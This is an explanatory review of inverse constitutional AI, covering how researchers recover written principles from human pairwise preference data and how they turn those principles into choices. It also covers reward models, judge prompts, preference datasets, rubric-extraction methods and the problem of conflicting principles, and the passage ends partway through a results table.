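# Recovering the Rules Behind Human Preferences: Inverse Constitutional AI and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons

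## What a pairwise comparison records and what it leaves out

Inverse constitutional AI is an attempt to find a short list of written rules that accounts for people's recorded choices between pairs of answers. The answers come from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers use the choices to train and rank these models. A pairwise comparison is the record of one choice. It contains only a prompt, two answers to it and a mark showing which answer the annotator (the person choosing) picked.

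In one recorded case, a user asks for fashion inspiration for a formal event. One answer recommends timeless pieces, such as a black tuxedo with a crisp white shirt and a bow tie. The other puts sustainability first and suggests renting an outfit or buying one second-hand. The annotator picked the first answer. Several different rules would produce this choice: "prefer the answer that describes actual clothes", "prefer the answer that doesn't moralize", "prefer the conventional suggestion" and "prefer the answer that doesn't mention the environment".

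Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) print this pair in *What's In My Human Feedback?* as an example of a pattern. In the dataset it comes from, an emphasis on sustainability lowers an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points, with length held constant. About 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centre or left, so the researchers doubt that indifference to the environment is the main cause. They suspect that the topic was irrelevant to these prompts. That seems right for the tuxedo, but less obviously right for another pair they print, where the user asks what drives the growth of remote work and the losing answer names environmental concerns. The record contains only the annotator's choice, so the researchers had to supply the explanation themselves, drawing on what they know about the annotators.

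### How developers use the choices

Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models that many requests have no correct answer to check against, and that people can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, collected such judgments. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each of its turns, chose which of two possible replies would continue the conversation. The researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and recovering the rules behind the choices means trying to formalise those intuitions.

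Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the choices to train a language model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model to score answers so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then generate new answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the language model from before this training.

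Leaderboards use the same kind of data to rank models. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The votes yield one score per model. These scores have commercial value. According to Lambert, the company that runs the site reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell evaluations to businesses. A single ranking also assumes that the voters want roughly the same thing, and *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) finds this assumption implicit in all benchmarks of this type.

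### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a a number r(a) and sets

P(a chosen over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Suppose the tuxedo answer scores 2.0 and the sustainability answer scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the probability that the tuxedo answer is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.22), or about 82%. Equal scores would give 50%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, because the formula uses only the difference.

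Training runs this calculation backwards. It starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the reward model's parameters so that its scores make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.20 if the annotator picked the tuxedo and about 1.70 if they picked the other answer. Training reduces the total penalty over many thousands of pairs. Because the reward model computes its score from the text, it can then score answers that no annotator saw.

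Chatbot Arena applies the formula to whole models instead of single answers. Its score is a normalised Bradley-Terry estimate, which replaced the Elo ratings familiar from chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that this estimate assumes an unbiased sample of match-ups. Bai and colleagues convert reward-model scores to Elo at about 174 points per unit, so the gap of 1.5 in the example corresponds to roughly 260 Elo points.

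Modelling preferences with one score per answer is a strong assumption. If annotators mostly prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no scores can fit, because r(a) would have to be greater than itself. Lambert lists such cycles among the ways human preferences depart from the theory that justifies a single scale, along with drift over time and sensitivity to how a question is framed.

The predictions can nonetheless be good. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models' probabilities matched the frequencies of actual choices very closely when the models were trained on helpfulness data alone, and were slightly under-confident when the models were trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. But the score doesn't show why a response was preferred, because it combines the effects of helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the design of the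 interface into one number.

A failure that Bai and colleagues report shows how much this matters. A user asks for help in understanding the US presidential election. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent explanation which puts the total number of electors at 270, when there are 538. The reward models strongly preferred the second. Had they learned to favour detail, a confident tone, or sheer length? The score is compatible with each. The researchers could see that something had gone wrong only because they had written both answers themselves and knew which was honest. (That is also a reason for caution: the models had trained only on machine-written text, so a hand-written pair was unfamiliar ground.)

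### Constitutional AI, forwards and backwards

In constitutional AI, developers first write down reasons for preferring one answer to another, as a list of principles called a constitution. One principle might be that the more polite answer is better. A language model then reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. Its choices replace human choices in training the reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful, but used the language model's choices to try to make it harmless as well, without human labels for harm.

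In this direction, the choices follow from the rules. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) poses the reverse task of finding a short constitution that lets a language model reproduce a given set of choices. It also provides a first algorithm for doing so.

Both directions depend on a judge model, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, print the full prompt for one of theirs, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt contains the user's request, the two answers and a paragraph that contrasts traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) with secular-rational ones. The judge must pick the more secular-rational answer and end its reply with a 1 or a 2. Since the order of the answers can affect the verdict, Zhang and colleagues run the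 judge twice, swapping the order the second time. If the verdicts conflict, they keep the one the model gave the higher probability.

On answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, this judge was right in 80% to 84% of cases, depending on the language. A similar judge for a second pair of values, economic and physical security against self-expression, was right in 88% to 91%. So even a judge given a single, defined criterion may err in up to a fifth of cases, and those errors carry over into any results based on its verdicts.

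A judge can also work without a constitution, given only a request to pick the better answer. Findeis and colleagues find that such default judges already agree strongly with ordinary human annotators, probably because the underlying models learned from similar preferences. This agreement is useful for labeling data cheaply, but it complicates the inverse task, because a judge that matches the annotators when given a constitution might have matched them just as well without it.

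### Who chose, between what, and under what instruction

Six datasets recur in this research. They differ in ways that change what a recorded choice means.

HH-RLHF is Bai and colleagues' public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons, in which US-based crowdworkers chose between replies that came mostly from Anthropic's own models. In half of the design, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other half, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. Anyone who inferred rules from these raw picks without knowing the instruction would get them backwards. The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later compared their own labels with the workers' on about 320 examples, the two agreed only about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. A rule that reproduced the researchers'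 labels perfectly would therefore have missed more than a third of the workers'.

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, records votes from members of the public, who ask their own questions and choose the answer they prefer or declare a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that presents the platform, announces the release of 100,000 votes. Findeis and colleagues also draw on an earlier release of 33,000.

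AlpacaEval is a small dataset of 648 pairs on general subjects. Four human annotators judged each pair, so their disagreements are visible. Findeis and colleagues reduce the four verdicts to a majority vote and break ties at random.

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people of diverse backgrounds and 21 language models. The organisers asked participants to talk about something that was important to them or reflected their values, and many chose contested subjects such as abortion or religion. At each turn, a participant ranked up to four answers, and researchers convert these rankings into pairs.

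Community Alignment, the source of the tuxedo example, follows PRISM in inviting annotators to talk about values. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each annotator chose among four answers from a single model, which the researchers had in most cases prompted to produce answers with diverse values. Annotators were given unusually explicit instructions to rely on their own opinion and disregard what the company or anyone else might value.

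Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 originally scored each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The difference between two answers' scores gives a comparison. Lambert counts the HelpSteer series among the best of the very few open datasets that come with a description of how the annotators worked.

Some of the information annotators provide is missing from the final dataset. Anthropic's interface let workers state how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so their data doesn't show which of the remaining preferences were strong. Lambert notes that an interface that allows ties yields different data from one that forces annotators to choose.

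The largest loss is the reasons behind people's choices, though Community Alignment keeps some of them. For 44% of its comparisons, the annotators wrote down why they chose as they did. One picked a plan for a bicycle tour because the list format made the route easier to follow. These notes are valuable, but they are the annotators' own accounts and can be wrong. Another annotator praised an answer for making clear that the design program Sketch was made for iOS, Apple's phone system, when the answer had named macOS, its computer system. Movva and colleagues also warn, drawing on psychology, that people generally describe their own reasoning poorly.

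### Three questions about a recovered rule

To measure how well a candidate rule fits the choices, one applies it to each pair and counts how often the result matches the annotator's choice. Infinitely many rules fit the tuxedo pair alone, and additional pairs eliminate some of them.

A rule can match the annotators' choices because it describes what influenced them, or because it correlates with something else that did. If the answers with environmental advice were also the ones that failed to address the request, a rule against environmental advice will fit well even if no annotator had any view on the environment. Findeis and colleagues say they cannot establish which rules the annotators used, and their software displays a warning about this whenever it produces a constitution.

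Pairwise comparisons also don't record which rules the annotators would endorse. Some of the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues extracted from AlpacaEval include a rule that the judge should prefer verbose or redundant answers. The researchers doubt that the annotators followed such a rule consciously. Even an annotator who was swayed by length might call the rule a mistake on seeing it written out, and ask for it to be removed from any constitution meant to guide a model.

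## Inverse constitutional AI: compressing choices into written principles

Findeis and colleagues state the reverse task as an optimisation problem. Call the annotators' original choices p_o. Give a judge model M a constitution c, have it choose between the answers in every pair, and call the resulting choices p_M(c). The task is to find the constitution

c* = arg max agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n.

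Here |c| is the number of principles in the constitution, n is a limit the researcher sets, and agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the judge and the annotators make the same choice, also called the constitution's reconstruction accuracy. Guessing gives 50%. Agreement depends on the judge model M, so two judge models may have different best constitutions for the same data.

The researchers call the result a lossy compression of the data, because a handful of principles can't reproduce every choice. For a small dataset, though, the constitution is much longer than the choices it summarises. One choice between two answers is one bit of information, so 30 choices take up about as much space as four letters of ordinary text, while five principles of ten words each run to about 300 letters. The constitution does save reading, since anyone who wants to know which answers the annotators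 favoured can read five sentences instead of hundreds of long answers. But 300 letters are also enough to record 30 choices one by one, so a good fit to so few pairs is weak evidence that the principles are general.

The limit n restricts this kind of memorising. Each principle in a list of five has to apply widely to be useful, whereas a list of fifty could include many that fit two or three pairs each. Findeis and colleagues varied n on an artificial dataset of 30 pairs made from three rules. Reconstruction accuracy averaged 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three principles would have been enough if the algorithm had always found each rule once, but it often missed or duplicated one. The researchers chose five, and warn that the best number for other data also depends on how many principles the judge model can handle at once.

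### From one pair to a tested principle

Testing every possible constitution is impractical. With only 100 candidate principles, there are about 75 million ways to pick five, and the judge would have to go through the whole dataset for each. The algorithm therefore scores principles one at a time. It generates candidates, clusters them, draws one from each cluster, tests these by votes and filters them by the results.

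To generate candidates, a language model reads one pair of answers at a time, with the annotator's choice marked, and proposes the most likely rules behind that choice. Each rule must be ten words or fewer and begin "Select the response that". By default, the model does this with two prompts. The first is neutral. In the second, the researchers tell the model that the annotator was looking for *bad* answers and request rules that name a bad trait. This claim is false for most datasets, but they included it because annotators do sometimes favour a bad trait, and in early trials it was difficult to get both kinds of rules from a single prompt.

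Suppose a dataset has 200 pairs and the model proposes three rules per prompt, which makes 1,200 candidates. In one pair, the chosen answer explains compound interest with a worked sum, and the model proposes "Select the response that gives concrete examples".

Many of the 1,200 candidates will mean nearly the same thing. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences with similar meanings, and the k-means algorithm groups these lists into k clusters. The principle about concrete examples might share a cluster with "offers practical examples" and "illustrates its main points". The algorithm then keeps one principle at random from each cluster, so k = 100 leaves 100 principles. A larger k leaves more principles to test in the next step, while a smaller k can discard a good principle before it is tested.

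In the test, the model goes through all 200 pairs again without seeing the annotators' choices. For each pair and each principle, it votes for the first answer, votes for the second or marks the principle as not applicable. Each request covers several principles to save money. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that votes returned together may influence one another, but expect the effect to be small for comparisons of this kind.

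The votes yield two figures for each principle. Coverage is the share of all pairs on which it casts a vote. Accuracy is the share of those votes that match the annotators' choices. The invented dataset might give these results:

| Select the response that... | Correct votes | Incorrect votes | Not applicable | Coverage | Accuracy | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives concrete examples | 52 | 28 | 120 | 40% | 65% | 24 |
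| is longer | 105 | 85 | 10 | 95% | 55% | 20 |
| uses a numbered list | 24 | 6 | 170 | 15% | 80% | 18 |
| mentions a black tuxedo | 3 | 0 | 197 | 1.5% | 100% | 3 |

The filter removes every principle whose votes don't help to reproduce the choices. It also removes those with coverage below 10%, including the tuxedo principle, despite its perfect accuracy. The algorithm ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n. With n = 2, the constitution would include the principles about concrete examples and length but not the numbered-list principle, even though it is the most accurate of the three.

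There is a good reason for ranking by this difference. Imagine a constitution that contains only the principle about concrete examples, and a judge that follows its votes and flips a coin whenever it doesn't apply. The judge gets 52 pairs right through the votes and about 60 of the other 120 by luck, which makes 112 out of 200, or 56%. In general, with N pairs,

expected reconstruction accuracy = 1/2 + (correct − incorrect) / 2N.

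The ranking judges each principle on its own, so the top five may not be the best set of five. If "offers practical examples" had ended up in a different cluster and scored 51 to 28, its difference of 23 would put it in second place, but it would add almost nothing because it would mostly favor the same responses in the same pairs as the first-place principle. To address this, Findeis and colleagues offer an optional step that clusters a longer list of top principles into n groups and keeps the highest-ranked principle from each.

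Measuring the reconstruction accuracy of the full constitution requires a separate run, in which the judge model receives all n principles in one prompt, with the instruction to follow them if they apply and to choose at random otherwise. The prompt doesn't cover conflicts between principles, so the judge has to resolve these itself.

### A test with planted rules

Nobody knows which rules real annotators used, so Findeis and colleagues began with artificial data whose rules they had chosen. Each of their three datasets has 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules.

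They call the first dataset *orthogonal* because they expected neither people nor language models to have strong views on its rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. For the first rule, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo write pairs of short funny stories, one about a person with a cat and one about a person with a dog, and marked the cat story as preferred. The *aligned* dataset follows rules that most people and models would accept: prefer truthful answers to false ones, helpful to useless, and polite to rude. In one set of pairs, the preferred answer correctly names the capital of the United States, and the other gives a made-up reason why it is Paris. The *unaligned* dataset contains the same pairs with every choice reversed.

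The researchers compared a default judge with one given a recovered constitution of five principles. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo throughout, at about five US cents per run, and averaged the results over six runs. The constitution raised reconstruction accuracy from 38% to 87% on the orthogonal data and from 0% to 84% on the unaligned data, but lowered it from 100% to 92% on the aligned data.

The constitutions often resemble the planted rules. One from the unaligned data includes principles favouring responses that lack enthusiasm, are dismissive in tone or contain inaccurate information. The most successful constitution from the orthogonal data correctly favours cats and lemon ice cream, but it also contains two principles favouring *blue*, when the rule was supposedly to prefer green. If green really was the preferred colour in the data, those principles should have made the judge get many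 of the ten colour pairs wrong, yet the best run got 29 of the 30 pairs right. Perhaps blue was in fact the preferred colour, and the paper describes the rule backwards. The published settings for generating the data fit this explanation, because they put the preferred option first for the stories and the ice-cream answers, and blue first for the colours. If the explanation is right, the algorithm found the rule that was in the data even though the paper described it incorrectly.

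However, the test was easy. The ten pairs for each rule all answer the same question, so a principle can succeed by describing a topic. "Provides incorrect details about the US capital", from the unaligned data, works for ten pairs but is little evidence of a general preference for falsehood. Findeis and colleagues also measured reconstruction accuracy on the same 30 pairs from which they had extracted the constitutions, though they kept separate test pairs for their AlpacaEval experiments. A small reward model that they trained and tested on the same 30 pairs scored 100% on all three datasets. On the unaligned data, reversing the default judge's choices also gives 100%, which no list of five principles matched on average. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find simple rules that run against the judge's own preferences, and that the judge can then follow them.

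### What happens without the tests

To see which steps matter, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time. They used the three artificial datasets and a version of AlpacaEval with every choice reversed, replacing GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-4o for the reversed data. The table gives average reconstruction accuracy over six runs, with the default judge added for comparison.

| Version | Orthogonal | Aligned | Unaligned | AlpacaEval, reversed |
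|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution (default judge) | 37.8% | 100% | 0% | 26.9% |
| Full algorithm | 86.7% | 92.2% | 84.4% | 66.4% |
| One neutral generation prompt, one principle per pair | 82.2% | 89.4% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Five pairs at once in the generation prompt | 83.3% | 98.3% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| No removal of duplicates | 80.0% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| No testing or filtering | 51.7% | 69.4% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

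Without testing and filtering, the algorithm picks its principles at random from the clusters, and accuracy falls sharply on every dataset. On the aligned data, a judge that is always right without a constitution is wrong in almost a third of cases when given an untested one. The false claim in one of the generation prompts is a likely cause, because it leads the model to propose rules such as preferring the ruder answer even when the annotator chose the polite one. The algorithm can detect these mistakes only by counting votes.

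The other differences are harder to interpret because results varied a great deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points for the single prompt on unaligned data. Keeping duplicates lowered accuracy on the orthogonal data, raised it on the reversed AlpacaEval data and made little difference elsewhere. The paper's discussion contradicts its own figures on the direction of some of these changes. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repeating a principle may help when a judge model tends not to follow it. They still recommend removing duplicates in most cases, because this saves money and makes the constitution easier to read.

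Proposing rules and then counting how well they fit long predates language models. In classical rule learning, a program generates many candidate rules and measures the support of each, which is the share of the data that satisfies it. Findeis and colleagues cite 2011 work by de Sá and colleagues that applied this method to rankings. Those candidate rules are formal conditions on recorded attributes, so a computer can check them exactly. A sentence such as "select the more polite response" can cover qualities that nobody recorded, and a non-expert can edit it, but applying it requires interpretation. Inverse constitutional AI uses a language model to interpret its principles, so an error in a vote may come from the principle or from the model's reading of it.

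### Improving the candidates

The tests can reject a poor principle but can't repair it, which Henneking and Beger (2025) see as the algorithm's bottleneck in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*. In their trials, the algorithm produced principles such as preferring the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The random draw can keep a principle like this and discard a better one from the same cluster. Henneking and Beger rewrote the generation prompt to elicit more general principles and replaced the random draw with a rule that keeps the principle closest to the centre of its cluster.

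Henneking and Beger compared the two versions on held-out judgments from three sources. For the first, GPT-4o had rewritten harmful answers from HH-RLHF according to five known principles. The changes to the method raised reconstruction accuracy on these from 92% to 94%, a difference of one pair out of 50. The second source was UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers. They used only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.8% on 500 test pairs. The third source was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, unaltered, where accuracy stayed at about 60.6% on 500 pairs. An irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% on the same pairs, only about four points below the extracted principles.

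Adding the UltraFeedback scores to the generation prompt was simpler and helped more, raising Henneking and Beger's accuracy on that dataset from 73.8% to 76.8%. Language models seem to infer the reason for a choice better when the prompt shows how strong the preference was.

The prompt is difficult to word because a principle has to be specific enough to explain the choice and general enough to apply to other choices. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), the prompt for both the original algorithm and a variant called ICAI+ requires the model to start from concrete differences between the two answers and then generalise them. Each principle must also concern a different aspect of quality.

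*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single explanation with a debate. A language model argues about each pair from the standpoints of several personas, and the algorithm derives its principles from the competing reasons. The paper tests this on two sets of comparisons covering creative writing and other creative work, where a choice plausibly depends on several criteria. It reports better average predictions than earlier methods based on principles, and language models acting as annotators preferred its constitutions. Some of the improvement in prediction may come from a change to the last stage, which uses decision trees as well as language models to turn principles into choices. The language models' preference is also weak evidence about why people made their choices, because a debate among personas can produce plausible reasons that no human annotator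 had.

Asking people is another way to get better candidate principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) extends inverse constitutional AI so that the constitution represents users' general expectations of AI as well as the preferences they show while using it. This changes the method's goal as well as its first step, because a principle can now enter the constitution without explaining any recorded choice.

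### Grouping comparisons before writing principles

At about the same time as Findeis and colleagues, Timothy Kostolansky developed a method with the same name that works in a different order. In his MIT thesis, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), he first clusters the comparisons and then has a language model write principles for each cluster. A model given many related choices together should be less likely to base a principle on a quirk of one pair. He tested the method on HH-RLHF and on a version of that dataset that he had relabelled according to known principles.

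By his own account, the method failed to extract a constitution because the clusters followed the topics of the conversations instead of the preferences. Two pairs about cooking resemble each other far more than either resembles a pair about tax law, even if the annotators chose the shorter answer in one and the longer answer in the other. Findeis and colleagues doubt that more emphasis on clustering would help, and cite their mixed results on removing duplicates.

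In a second version of their algorithm, Henneking and Beger tried to avoid the problem by converting both answers in a pair into lists of numbers and clustering the pairs by the difference between the lists. If both answers are about cooking, the subtraction should remove most of what they share, including the topic. They used three embedding models, one each for content, style and sentiment, and then selected groups of three similar pairs to put into a joint generation prompt. On artificial data, at least two of the three pairs in each of the best five groups came from the same planted principle.

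The gain was again uneven. Compared with the original algorithm, reconstruction accuracy rose from 71.2% to 76.2% on the filtered UltraFeedback pairs, but by only 0.1 percentage points on the unaltered HH-RLHF pairs. Henneking and Beger note that the differences between answers in HH-RLHF are so subtle that people struggle to guess which one was chosen without the labels. The method also requires considerable computation, since it has to process every pair with three embedding models before writing any principles.

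They also had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each recovered constitution matched the planted one. The second version scored 5.4 and the original algorithm 5.0. But the planted constitution scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, so these ratings are a poor way to measure a difference of 0.4.

Kostolansky and Manyika (2024) proposed another variant that starts from a seed constitution and revises it repeatedly. According to Findeis and colleagues, this method tests a principle by measuring how much probability the judge model, given the principle, assigns to the annotator's choice, rather than by collecting a vote. A principle that raises this probability from 45% to 49% counts as an improvement, although the vote stays the same. The signal should be less noisy, but many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and the experiments used Llama-2-7b, a relatively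 weak open model.

### From constitutions to scoring rubrics

Closely related research extracts rubrics, or lists of criteria for judging answers, to replace or improve reward models. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang et al., 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, which changes how the algorithm writes and selects candidates.

In Auto-Rubric, a language model writes criteria for one pair and then uses them to judge that pair. If they lead to the wrong answer, it revises them and tries again, up to ten times. Xie and colleagues criticise inverse constitutional AI for often lacking verification. This is unfair in one respect, since Findeis and colleagues' earlier algorithm tests every surviving principle on the whole dataset, although it discards those that fail instead of revising them.

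To choose among the accumulated criteria, Xie and colleagues use a measure called the coding rate. It treats the embedding of each criterion as an arrow and is large when the arrows point in many different directions. If E is the matrix of embeddings for a set R of criteria, and ε is a tolerance that they set to 0.5, then

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|)).

For one criterion with an arrow of length 1, C is ½ log 5, or about 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding a criterion whose arrow is at right angles to the first raises it to ½ log 9, or about 1.10. The algorithm repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises C most, and stops when the gain becomes negligible. In the experiment, it stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria, which a language model then arranged under five headings.

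This handles duplicates more systematically than a random draw from clusters. But the formula doesn't use the annotators' choices, so a criterion that fits its own pair but contradicts most other pairs can stay on the list as long as it is unusual. Findeis and colleagues' filter would remove such a criterion.

Xie and colleagues compared the two methods on four benchmarks, with three judge models. The figures are average accuracies.

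| Judge model | No rubric | Inverse constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric (criteria from human choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3% | 87.8% | 88.9% |

Auto-Rubric's largest advantage over inverse constitutional AI, 2.7 points with Qwen3-32B, comes almost entirely from JudgeBench, where it scored 81% and inverse constitutional AI scored 71%. On the other three benchmarks, the two methods were within a point. In separate trials with the same judge, revising the criteria improved accuracy by about two points over writing them once. Selection by coding rate improved accuracy by one to three points over random selection, though the researchers didn't test k-means clustering in its place.

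Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible because, on one benchmark, the Qwen3-8B judge scored 80.9% with a rubric from 70 pairs, while a reward model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. This comparison does not account for the judge's earlier training, which produced most of its performance. The judge scored 74.4% without any rubric, so the 70 pairs added about 6.5 points. Another trained reward model in the same comparison averaged 90.9% across the benchmarks, higher than every judge with a rubric.

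Other researchers train models to write or use rubrics. OpenRubrics (Xie et al., 2025) generates criteria by contrasting the chosen and rejected answers, filters them for consistency and trains on about 35,700 synthetic pairs. It does not explicitly check for redundancy. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents a method that trains two models, one to write a rubric for each prompt and one to judge by it. Both learn from whether the final verdict matches the recorded choice. *CDRRM* (2026) also tailors criteria to the prompt and aims to reduce overlap between them.

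The judge may follow a bad rubric as readily as a good one, and training can address this weakness too. *C2* (2026) describes training on both helpful and misleading rubrics synthesised from 5,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% on the paper's benchmarks, matching a reward model that used rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text. Its method checks each rubric against the original choice, then groups the criteria into a compact list for use across prompts.

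Methods that write a new rubric for every prompt drop the limit n on the length of the account. Their rubrics can require a worked calculation in an answer about compound interest and a sense of menace in a ghost story, which probably helps the methods predict choices. But a thousand prompts produce a thousand rubrics, and someone who wants to know what the annotators generally preferred still has to find what the rubrics have in common.

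## Why a list of principles is not yet a decision rule

Someone asks a chatbot how compound interest works and whether to fix the rate on their savings. Answer A explains compound interest in three plain sentences and skips the second question. Answer B covers both questions but is longer and less plain. Suppose an algorithm has recovered three principles from the annotators' other choices: prefer the answer that addresses every part of the request, prefer the shorter answer, and prefer the answer in plainer language. The first principle favours B, the other two favour A, and nothing in the list settles which answer should win.

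*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford et al., June 2026) argues that every constitution of this kind lists what matters but omits how to choose when principles conflict, when several repeat one another, or when none applies. A decision rule must cover these cases. The executor has to supply whatever the list leaves out, so reconstruction accuracy measures the list and the executor together.

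### Three votes and two possible winners

Suppose three principles apply to a pair of responses, A and B. The first favors B and matched the annotators' choices in 72% of the pairs where it applied. The other two favor A and matched in 60% each. A majority vote selects A, two to one. A priority rule follows the most accurate principle that applies, so it selects B.

A third procedure gives heavier votes to more reliable principles. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate a 1982 theorem by Nitzan and Paroush about combining the advice of several experts. Suppose each expert is right with a known probability p, their errors are independent, and the two options are equally likely to be correct at the outset. The rule with the fewest errors then adds up the votes, giving each expert the weight

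w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An expert who is right half the time gets a weight of 0. If principles are treated as experts, one with 72% accuracy gets a weight of 0.94 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41. When one 72% principle favors B and two 60% principles favor A, B therefore scores 0.94 to A's 0.81, which gives a 53% chance that the annotator picked B.

Recovered principles rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Short answers tend to be plain, so the two principles that favour A will often agree. If they always did, they would carry no more information than one principle, and A's total should be 0.41. The accuracies are also estimates. An estimate of 72% from 100 votes has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and if the true figure were 69%, the weight would drop to 0.80 and A would win. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when the accuracies have to be estimated, no rule is best for all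 their possible true values.

All three procedures are consistent with the principles as written. A constitution could determine which one to use only by including a ranking, weights or an instruction to count. The original algorithm does rank its principles, but its judge prompt doesn't present the ranking as an order of priority.

Under the test that Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, a set of criteria supports a verdict only if every weighting the criteria permit favours the same answer. In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single way and stays within 12 words, so each meets two of the four criteria. If the first answer's two criteria carry 35% of the weight each and the others 15% each, it wins 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, it loses by the same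 margin. Pan and colleagues would withhold a verdict here, or require the evaluator to state the extra premise that produces one.

Such conflicts may be fairly rare when there are few criteria. In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared answers on four criteria as well as overall, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none in 78% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then let each criterion count for between 20% and 40% of the total, which also settles the cases where three criteria oppose one. The results contradicted the person's overall choice in 3.9% of those cases, compared with 0.9% where the criteria didn't conflict. Both figures may understate how often the rule fails, since people can adjust their four scores to suit the answer they already prefer. Conflicts can also arise in far more ways among the 30 principles of a constitution than among four criteria.

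### The same principles under five executors

Clifford and colleagues separate three jobs: proposing principles from the annotators' choices, applying each principle to produce its votes, and turning the principles or their votes into a final choice, which is the executor's job. A single language model can do all three, which makes it hard to tell which job produced a good or bad result.

The paper compared five executors. One is a judge model that receives the whole constitution. The other four use only the principles' votes: a majority count, a priority rule, a decision tree (a flowchart, learned from the training pairs, that checks one principle's vote at a time), and LightGBM, a program that adds up the results of many small trees.

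The experiment ran six language models, from DeepSeek v3.1 to the small GPT-5.4-nano, on three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM), giving 18 combinations. Each dataset supplied 520 or 800 pairs for training and 128 or 400 for testing. The researchers built each constitution by repeatedly adding the candidate principle that most improved the majority count on the training pairs, until it had 30 principles. The table gives average reconstruction accuracy for principles from the original algorithm (ICAI) and from ICAI+, the researchers' improved version.

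| Executor | Training, ICAI | Training, ICAI+ | Held-out, ICAI | Held-out, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 66.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority count | 69.5% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority rule | 65.2% | 67.6% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 70.4% | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 67.2% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

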